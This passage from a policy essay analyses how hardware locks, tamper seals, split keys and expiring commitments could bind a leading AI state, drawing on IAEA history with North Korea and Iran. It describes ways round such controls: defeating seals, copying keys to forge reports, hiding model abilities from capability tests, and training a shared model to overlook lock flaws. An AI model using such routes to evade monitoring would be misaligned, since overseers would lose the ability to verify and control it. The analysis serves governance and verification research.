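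Aarne and Petrie accept the argument for one situation, in which breaking the rules briefly would be enough to cause a catastrophe or win a decisive strategic advantage. If chips reported almost in real time, the leader might have only hours to complete the whole operation, and in April 2025 they did not think it plausible that it could be done that fast. This seems right for training a new model, which takes much longer. It is less reassuring about a model that the leader has already trained and could use for a large cyberattack overnight.

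### What a warning is worth

The model leaves out the rival's other response, which is to fight. In the numerical case, the rival gets 50 if the lock holds, 10 if it fails and 35 by attacking now, so without any warning it needs a holding probability of at least 0.625. Now suppose it detects 80 per cent of failures early enough to fight on today's terms. It will wait if

50h + (1 − h)(0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10) ≥ 35

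which requires h to be only 0.25. If the warning comes late, when fighting would bring the rival 20 instead of 35, the requirement rises to about 0.53.

| Share of failures detected | What the rival can still get by fighting | Holding probability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.625 |
| 40% | 35 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 35 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 20 | 0.50 |

The value of a warning to the rival depends only on what the rival can still do in response, so a system that catches every failure late is no better for it than one that catches two in five early.

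War is more likely than the figure of 0.25 suggests. If the lock had only that chance of holding and the rival fought whenever it detected a failure, the chance of war would be 60 per cent. The rival would still be right to wait, mainly because it could fight later on the same terms.

Detection prevents a war only if it discourages the leader from breaking the lock. The leader gets 50 by leaving the lock alone. If it breaks the lock, it gets 90 when the rival fails to notice and 35 when the rival notices and fights. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of noticing, the leader can expect 46 from breaking the lock, slightly less than it gets by leaving it alone. It would break the lock if that chance fell below about 73 per cent.

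A late warning removes this restraint. By the time the rival can get only 20 from a war, the leader can get 50, the same as it had under the lock. The leader then loses nothing even if detection is certain, and any chance of escaping notice makes the attempt worthwhile. This assumes that the leader chooses to break the lock, but the same calculation applies if its AI finds a flaw by accident, because the leader still has to decide whether to use it.

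False alarms are another danger. A lock might have a 90 per cent chance of holding, with an alarm that goes off for 80 per cent of broken locks but also for 10 per cent of intact ones. After an alarm, the chance that the lock has failed is then 47 per cent. The rival accepts at most a 37.5 per cent chance of failure, so it attacks even though the lock is probably intact. The leader would have good reason to let inspectors in to show that the alarm was false. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught in a violation could likewise accept more intrusive inspections for a time to rebuild trust. They add that if inspectors found one secret data centre, everyone would wonder how many others they had missed.

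### North Korea and Iran took the open way out

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has used this kind of detection for decades. It fits seals and cameras to nuclear equipment and storage sites. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but it should show an inspector if someone did.

Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor at Yongbyon and a plant there that could extract plutonium from used fuel. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how the freeze ended. On 12 December 2002, North Korea told the Agency that it was lifting the freeze, asked it to remove the seals and cameras, and said it would act alone if the Agency was slow to do so. The Agency urged North Korea to leave them in place and proposed a meeting of experts. On 21 December, North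 Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor. Over the next three days it moved on to a pond holding more than 8,000 used fuel rods, the fuel factory and the plutonium plant. On 27 December it told the Agency that the inspectors should leave.

North Korea announced what it would do nine days before it started, and inspectors were living at the site when it began. There was also some time to respond, since experts cited by the Los Angeles Times (2002) thought it would take weeks to turn the rods into weapons-grade plutonium. But the Agency could only write letters and appeal to its member states, none of which stopped the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In the table's terms, the detection rate was 100 per cent, and the failure to stop the programme belongs in the middle column.

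The seals also covered only the plutonium facilities. In October 2002, the Agency had asked North Korea about an American report of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb, but got no direct answer. Even a perfect seal could not have detected activity at a plant that inspectors had never seen.

Iran withdrew more gradually. In February 2021, it stopped carrying out the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the two sides agreed that the cameras would keep running but that the recordings would stay in Iran under seal, for the Agency to use if Iran returned to the deal. Inspectors could therefore still use the recordings to help reconstruct past activity if they later received them, but not to detect a violation as it happened. A verification agreement for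 AI chips would have the same defect if the leading state could withhold the chips' reports.

In June 2021, an incident at an Iranian workshop that made centrifuge parts damaged some of the Agency's equipment and destroyed data. The Agency installed replacement cameras that December but could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. A nervous rival could have read this as an exit or as cheating, although Iran had not openly withdrawn and no cheating had been proven.

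Iran withdrew from the monitoring openly a year later. On 8 June 2022, it announced that the 27 cameras the Agency was using to monitor the deal would have to go, and the Agency's inspectors started taking them down the next day. The Agency's director general warned that after a gap in monitoring of more than three to four weeks, ordinary checks would no longer be enough to confirm what Iran declared. The gap lasted far longer, and the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the Agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and will never be able to restore that knowledge.

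In June 2025, three years after the cameras were removed, Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. The attacks show that force can end monitoring, though after such a gap they were not simply a response to the loss of the cameras. The Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation by law. After more attacks in February 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) could give no information about the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Before the first attacks, the Agency had estimated that the stockpile included about 441 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent. Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports that in October 2026 the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that the Agency still could not confirm that Iran had diverted none of its nuclear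 material. A rival that bombed data centres after a warning might likewise lose its ability to monitor the chips that survived.

Iran was much weaker than the states that attacked it, and North Korea was much weaker than the United States. The case that worries an AI leader's rivals is harder in this respect, because the state that left an AI agreement might be the strongest of all.

Nuclear inspectors also know better how much time they have. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain that the Agency can decide how often to inspect a state by calculating its breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Nobody can calculate an equivalent for AI, because nobody can reliably predict what a given amount of computation will produce. Computation also leaves no physical trace for a visiting inspector to find. Both points favour chips that report continuously over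 occasional visits, but even with continuous reports, the rival would not know how long it had left to act.

### Seals that look intact

Open exits don't show whether a state could have beaten the seals in secret. The best evidence on that comes from the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, where a team spent years attacking seals. The team counted a seal as defeated only if an attacker removed it and put it back, or replaced it with a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. North Korea's removal of the seals would not have counted, because anyone could see that they were gone.

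Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, reports that his team defeated all 244 of the seals it had studied closely, including some for nuclear use. For half of them, one practised person with simple tools needed no more than 43 seconds. The typical attack needed $5 of tools and supplies and took 12 minutes to invent. Expensive electronic seals were not much better than cheap mechanical ones, and each extra dollar in price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, report that they learned to defeat every seal in a smaller set of 94.

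The results are less certain than they sound, because the team confirmed only 7 per cent of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. For another 34 per cent, it had no users to test against and relied on its own judgement. It also found simple, cheap countermeasures to 60 per cent of the attacks, mostly changes in how people fitted and checked the seals. An inspector who knows how an attack works has a much better chance of spotting it, so a rival is at a disadvantage if its AI cannot find the attacks that the leader's AI can.

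The tests also do not show that any state has fooled the IAEA this way. In the known cases, states left openly. But the Agency's reports would not include a state that had defeated the safeguards undetected, so the lack of such cases in them is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

Johnston thinks ordinary seals have a basic design flaw. They have to store evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to erase it or fit a new seal. He prefers what he calls anti-evidence seals, which hold a piece of information from the start and destroy it when somebody tampers with them. The attacker then has nothing to erase, and an inspector who finds the information missing knows that somebody tampered with the seal. A flexHEG that wipes its secret key during an attack works on the same principle, since it can no longer sign its reports.

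But an attacker who copies the key before the device can wipe it can sign false reports, as Chuang and colleagues did with an Intel machine. A verification agreement therefore also depends on a lock, the one protecting the key. If the leader secretly breaks it, the rival keeps receiving reports that all is well. As the leader's AI improves, the share of violations the rival detects may fall, just as the probability that a lock holds does under a ruleset.

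The rival can protect itself by not relying on the chips alone. If the chips' reports would reveal 60 per cent of violations, and spies, satellites and power records would independently reveal half, together they would reveal 80 per cent. If a stolen key made the chips' reports useless, the rate would fall to 50 per cent. That is well below the 73 per cent needed to deter the leader in the numerical case, but much better than detecting no violations.

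The better agreement for the rival may change as the leader grows stronger. While the leader still fears the rival's response, it has to cheat in secret, and good detection may be enough to deter it. Once it no longer fears the response, it can announce its departure, as North Korea did. Reports are then useless, and only chips that block the forbidden training would slow the leader down, unless it had already found a way to unlock them. Aarne and Petrie suggest combining the two approaches, with chips that block certain kinds of especially dangerous training and report safety tests on other powerful models. The rival's chips would still be locked for the most dangerous work, where a secret escape by the leader would hurt the rival most.

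## Can a lock be kept out of its builder's reach?

A chip that blocks forbidden training can slow even a leader that no longer fears its rival, but only until the leader learns to unlock it. The two states could strengthen the lock, let others control part of it, set a time limit on it, restrain the growth that threatens it, or give the leader less reason to escape.

### Locks that the other side designs

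If the leader designs the device that restrains it, the rival has to worry that the device contains a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design and make the secure enclosures for the other bloc's chips. The rival would then want the leader's enclosures to be as strong as possible, and the leader's government could not get the design secrets from a company at home. The rival might hide a backdoor in the enclosures, but it would gain little if the leader kept the rival's engineers away from the chips.

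They would not extend this swap to the guarantee processor, which decides what the chip may do, because a flaw there could let the rival restrict the leader's chips in unexpected ways. Instead, they suggest a stricter version of the three-processor vote described earlier. Each device would contain two processors built to the same specification, one from each bloc, and would lock down if their outputs ever differed. A third country could also trust the device, as long as it didn't think the two blocs were colluding. The extra parts might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost.

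A rival could exploit this arrangement by planting a trigger that made its own processor disagree, which would stop the leader's chips. Both states also need to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the two processors. Aarne and Petrie propose putting one enclosure inside another, with each bloc making one.

Nesting one state's enclosure inside the other's lets both states trust the same device, but doesn't make the device much harder for the leader to open than a single enclosure made by the rival would. The leader knows how its own layer works, so only the rival's layer gives much protection against the leader.

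These designs make it much harder for the leader to plant a flaw, but they don't stop it from finding one that nobody planted. The rival may also be worse at engineering, in which case the enclosure it builds for the leader's chips would be weaker. Leskelä thinks that AI systems of similar capability could jointly build an arbitrator and be fairly confident that none of them had secretly biased it. Similar capability matters for states too, so they would do best to design the locks together before the leader is far ahead.

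### Rules that the leader cannot change alone

Even a perfect enclosure won't bind the leader if the leader can sign a more permissive rule by itself. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, the manufacturer puts the public keys of a few major states or blocs into each guarantee processor. The processor accepts a new rule only if all of them have signed it, so the leader cannot loosen the rules without its rival's consent.

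The rival also cannot tighten the rules without the leader's consent. The most risk-tolerant signatory decides how strict the rules can be, and every additional signatory makes agreement harder. If each signatory would independently accept a sensible new rule 90 per cent of the time, three would all accept it 73 per cent of the time, and ten only 35 per cent. The leader may welcome a deadlock, because a rule can weaken if it is left unchanged. For example, a cap on the computation used for a model allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve.

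The alternative is to let k votes out of n change the rules. A state then needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change alone. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few.) If a change needs seven of ten votes, for example, a state needs four to block it. A coalition with enough votes to change the rules could throttle the type of chip that the leader mainly uses, or make the leader share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. But a state that didn't know whether it would become the leader might accept majority voting as protection against whichever state did.

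Some of the control over the safeguards could be given to other people inside the leading state. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. The wording would matter, because an AI-enabled first strike might be quick and involve no soldiers. A bill proposed in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. The rules on covert action have a similar gap, since a president can sometimes limit reports to eight members of Congress and keep renewing the restriction. Closing these gaps would make it harder for one person to break the promise, but would do little to stop a government that was united in wanting to break it.

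### A secret that nobody holds

Secret splitting divides a key among several holders so that none of them can work it out alone. Suppose the secret is 7. Its owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, with a random slope, say 3. The first holder gets the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see where it crosses the axis. A holder with only one point can draw a line through it from any number on the axis, so the point doesn't reveal which number is right. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes every possible secret equally likely.) To require k holders instead of two, the owner replaces the line with a curve that takes k points to determine.

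This protection doesn't weaken as computers improve. A fast enough machine can break an ordinary cipher by trying every key until it recognises the right one. But the holder of a single point has no way to recognise the right secret, so even a superintelligent AI couldn't help a leader work it out from that point alone.

The method suits things both states want to lock away, such as the release code for a weapon or a finished AI model that they consider too dangerous to run. They could even split the model itself into two files, each useless without the other. One state would keep a random file the same size as the model, and the other would keep the model scrambled with that file.

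The holders have to combine the pieces to use the secret, though, and whoever controls the machine where they do so may be able to copy it. The leader might also have kept a copy from before the split, so the states would have to generate a key jointly, in equipment they both trusted. Even with a split key, signatures might be forged if a better method or a new kind of computer could solve the mathematical problems that common signature schemes rely on. The leader could also bribe a holder, steal the missing piece or train another model.

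Choosing who holds the pieces of the secret raises the same difficulty as choosing the signatories. If any two of three states can recover the secret, the leader needs only one accomplice. If all three are necessary, the rival has a veto, but any state can prevent recovery by losing its piece or refusing to produce it. The mathematics can guarantee that the leader lacks the key, but it can't rule out the leader disabling the safeguards without it.

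### Chips that no state can make alone

A leading state that cannot unlock its chips could still build new ones without the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading out the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. They note that no single state has the whole supply chain for frontier chips today, so this would partly preserve the current situation.

The succession problem would be less severe for hardware because chips go out of date quickly. A leader that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to keep buying new ones from its suppliers, who could refuse to sell if the leader stopped fitting the locks.

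The leader would still have the chips it already owned, and better algorithms could let it do more with them. It could also try to develop the stages of production it lacked. If that would take ten years with today's methods, but AI made the work five times as fast, the leader would depend on its suppliers for only two years. Every state would also have to accept the risk that a war, a blockade or a quarrel could cut off its chips, which is why many governments want factories at home. In the extreme form of this dependence, each state would keep a large share of its computing power on the other's territory as a hostage.

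### Commitments that run out

A lock that has to last forever gives attackers unlimited time. Petrie and colleagues instead describe binding commitments with a fixed term. A state would place its chips under rules that even it could not remove until the term ended, and it could use the chips to prove to other states that it had done so. No state would have to accept a common rule-maker.

Each state would avoid a gap by renewing its commitment well before it expired. Suppose commitments last two years and come up for renewal after one. If the leader refuses to renew, its chips remain locked for another year, and the rival has that long to respond. If the rival can still fight at even odds during that year, the leader does better by renewing. Early renewal deals with a sudden, open exit like North Korea's, but the leader could still break the lock secretly.

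The leader loses its reason to renew if it grows so strong, in ways the lock doesn't cover, that it no longer fears a war. A long record of renewals would not be very reassuring either. As Leskelä points out, when the stakes start low and rise over time, most agents prefer to be honest early on, whatever they plan to do later.

Neither state will want to commit first. Petrie and colleagues suggest that they take turns committing a portion of their chips. If each step covers a tenth of a state's chips, the state that goes first risks only that tenth if the other doesn't follow.

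A flexHEG chip stops working when its update expires, whereas the expiry of a binding commitment leaves the owner free to use the chip as it likes. Aarne and Petrie suggest that updates last about a month in the first versions, while engineers are still finding faults, and perhaps three months or more later. Expiry is more reliable than an off switch because the owner controls which signals reach the chip and could block an order to stop. To keep the chip running without a new update, the owner would have to forge a signed permission, which it cannot do unless it defeats the signature scheme.

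Frequent updates can improve the lock's software but not its casing. Even if attackers' ability doubles every six months, it grows by only about 40 per cent between quarterly updates. The software can keep up as long as defenders keep finding and fixing its flaws.

### What happens if somebody refuses to sign?

Expiring updates also let any signatory with a veto hold the others hostage, since it can demand concessions in return for its signature.

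Aarne and Petrie would let fewer signatories extend existing rules but still require all of them to agree to new ones. If one signature were enough for an extension, no state could use its refusal to sign as leverage over the others. But the leader could then sign a strict new rule in public, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer rule existed.

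Requiring a majority for extensions would prevent one state from withholding them alone, but two of three blocs could still do so to make demands of the third. With only a leader and a rival, either the leader can extend the old rules by itself or each state can stop the other's chips. This remedy therefore needs a third signatory that neither of them controls.

The secret extension has two other possible fixes. Chips could report which version of the rules they were running and block any return to an earlier one, but the leader might then claim that chips that failed to report had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each state's signing key could sit inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research. This fix depends on another device meant to be tamper-proof, which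 the leader might eventually open.

A refusal would be less damaging if chips with expired rules could fall back on a limited set of permitted tasks instead of stopping completely. A state could then keep running ordinary AI services during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into the first versions, and think major states would still reject any arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

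A more radical choice is to make every update optional. Owners would then install only the updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules would only get looser over time. No state could use updates to coerce another, but nobody could make the leader fix a flaw it was exploiting.

### Holding back the lead itself

The remedies so far are meant to keep the safeguards secure even as the leader's abilities grow. The states could instead limit that growth. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of guarantee that a leader might offer. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead in AI. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader can pull ahead but promises that its AI will not threaten other states' security, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

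They list several ways to preserve the balance, none of which is complete:

| Measure | How the leader might still gain |
|---|---|
| Cap the computation or data used to train a model | Better algorithms |
| Cap the total computing power in data centres | Better algorithms |
| Cap models' scores on tests of ability | Hiding abilities, or running more copies |
| Share access to the best models | Running more copies |
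| Give each bloc a veto over large training runs | Training on unlocked chips |
| Move all frontier development into a joint project | A secret project outside it |
| Cap the size of armed forces | Cyberattacks, better strategy or persuasion |

Under the first measure, the balance could shift even if the lock held. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the same amount of computation would do 27 times as much after three years. A state with more chips could also run more AI researchers and so find better algorithms sooner. The second measure would restrain this feedback. Aarne and Petrie note that it would not need flexHEGs, because the states could enforce it by tracking chips through the supply chain. The leader would then have no lock to break, though it could try to hide chips.

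The leader could share its best model with the rival, which could use it to look for flaws in the leader's locks. The leader would install the model on the rival's flexHEG chips so that the rival could use it privately and the leader could not take it back. The rival could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. However, the leader might have trained the model to overlook some flaws.

Sovereignty guarantees would require less of the leader but are harder to verify. States can name some technologies that would threaten a nuclear deterrent, such as very advanced missile defence, which a treaty has restricted before, but nobody can list the technologies that AI has yet to invent. The rival might have to monitor the leader's entire research system to verify that it was developing none of them. Aarne and Petrie think this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI on flexHEG chips eventually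 does most research, but it would still be very intrusive.

The two states will probably disagree about which guarantee to adopt, and the leader's bargaining position improves with time. In the numerical case, the rival can get 35 from a war when the odds are even, 20 when the leader's odds of winning reach 65 per cent, and 5 when they reach 80 per cent, so its threat to fight becomes weaker. Aarne and Petrie argue that a lagging state may therefore prefer to use its military and economic leverage early to press for a balance-of-power guarantee. If it accepts a sovereignty guarantee and later faces an unforeseen threat, it will have to negotiate from great technological and economic weakness. Nuclear weapons would still give it some leverage, but less than it had at the start.

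The leader would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep most of the benefits of its lead, but this guarantee needs a stronger lock. If the balance holds, the rival's AI remains good enough to search for flaws, and other states remain strong enough to punish a breach. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader's ability to defeat the lock may grow while the rival's ability to inspect it falls behind, so the leader's promise would be much harder to believe.

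### Constraints that AI systems pass on

One proposed solution to the succession problem was for each AI system to help build only successors that had the same constraint. Patell and Guest doubted that developers could make this rule work, and feared that it would prevent corrections and entrench bad principles.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that such a constraint could last, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain plausible. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and want other things. An institution staffed by AGI could store a complete copy of a system that understood the institution's original purpose, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons. Digital error correction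 would keep the copy exact, and duplicates in many places would protect it from accidents.

The systems doing the daily work would still have to learn, and their goals might shift as they learned. In a difficult case, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original system and ask for its judgement. It could also brief several copies differently and follow the majority. In the earlier example, a constraint with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each handover had about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. If five copies judged each handover by majority vote, and each was independently right 95 per cent of the time, that chance would rise to about 99 per cent. But copies of one system may make the same mistakes, in which case the vote would add little.

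Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) extends the idea to treaties. Two countries could agree that all their military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots would follow a treaty and prevent anyone from building systems that did not. This would address the succession problem, since the existing systems would enforce the treaty on their own replacements. Each country would have to verify the other's compliance, which would require researchers to be able to work out an AI's goals from its weights.

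This evidence is about what might be feasible, and it depends on progress that has not happened. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has yet solved how to give an advanced AI the intended goals. They also say the necessary technology might arrive some time after AGI. The rival needs reassurance before then, while it can still stop the leader. Even at best, other locks would have to hold until this one was ready.

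The strongest claim in "AGI and Lock-In", that an institution could last for millions of years, depends on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set it up and giving it the power to defend itself. Such an institution would have the dominance the rival feared the leader would have, so the rival would need to be certain that the leader had not shaped the institution in the leader's favour.

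The objection about bad principles becomes more serious if the method works. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves warn that a stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk, although stability might also help preserve liberal democracy. But a treaty need not last forever. Two states could include an expiry date or allow the constraint to be changed with their joint signatures. They could then correct a dangerous mistake together, but either could block a correction that the other urgently needed.

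### Giving the leader less to gain

A leader that could break the lock might still leave it alone if it was already getting most of what it wanted. In the numerical case, breaking out would bring the leader 90, minus K for the money, effort and damaged relations involved. The leader therefore has no motive to break out if its share under the lock is at least 90 − K. The rival can let the leader have up to 65 and still do as well as it would by fighting, so a deal is possible if K is at least 25.

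The leader then has to lose a lot by breaking the lock, but the lock doesn't have to be unbreakable. If the leader would lose 30 by breaking it, the rival could offer the leader 60 and keep 40, which is better than the 35 it would get from a war. But if AI cut that loss to 20, the leader would want 70, and the rival would rather fight than keep only 30.

Detection makes the deal easier. Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance of noticing an attempt early enough to fight on today's terms. The leader can then expect 73.5 from trying, before subtracting the cost of the attempt, so a cost of only 13.5 would deter a leader with a share of 60.

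Concessions also make the rival less tolerant of other failures. A rival with a share of 50 will keep waiting only if the holding probability is at least 0.625, while one with a share of 40 needs at least 0.83. A larger offer to the leader therefore helps only if it makes a break-out much less likely.

The rival should compensate the leader in stages, since a leader that had received everything in advance would have nothing to lose by breaking the lock. It should also avoid offering territory, minerals or chip-making equipment, which could help the leader escape the lock. Trade terms or support for the leader's diplomatic aims might be safer, though anything that makes the leader richer may eventually make it stronger. Patell and Guest point to benefits that both sides could share, such as using AI to eradicate diseases.

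This remedy depends on what the leader wants. A government that mainly cares about wealth and security may accept a generous settlement. One that wants supremacy for its own sake might value domination at 120 instead of 90. If it lost 30 by breaking the lock, it would still gain 90 overall, well above an offer of 65. The rival cannot easily tell which kind of government it faces, or which kind will be in office when the lock can be broken.
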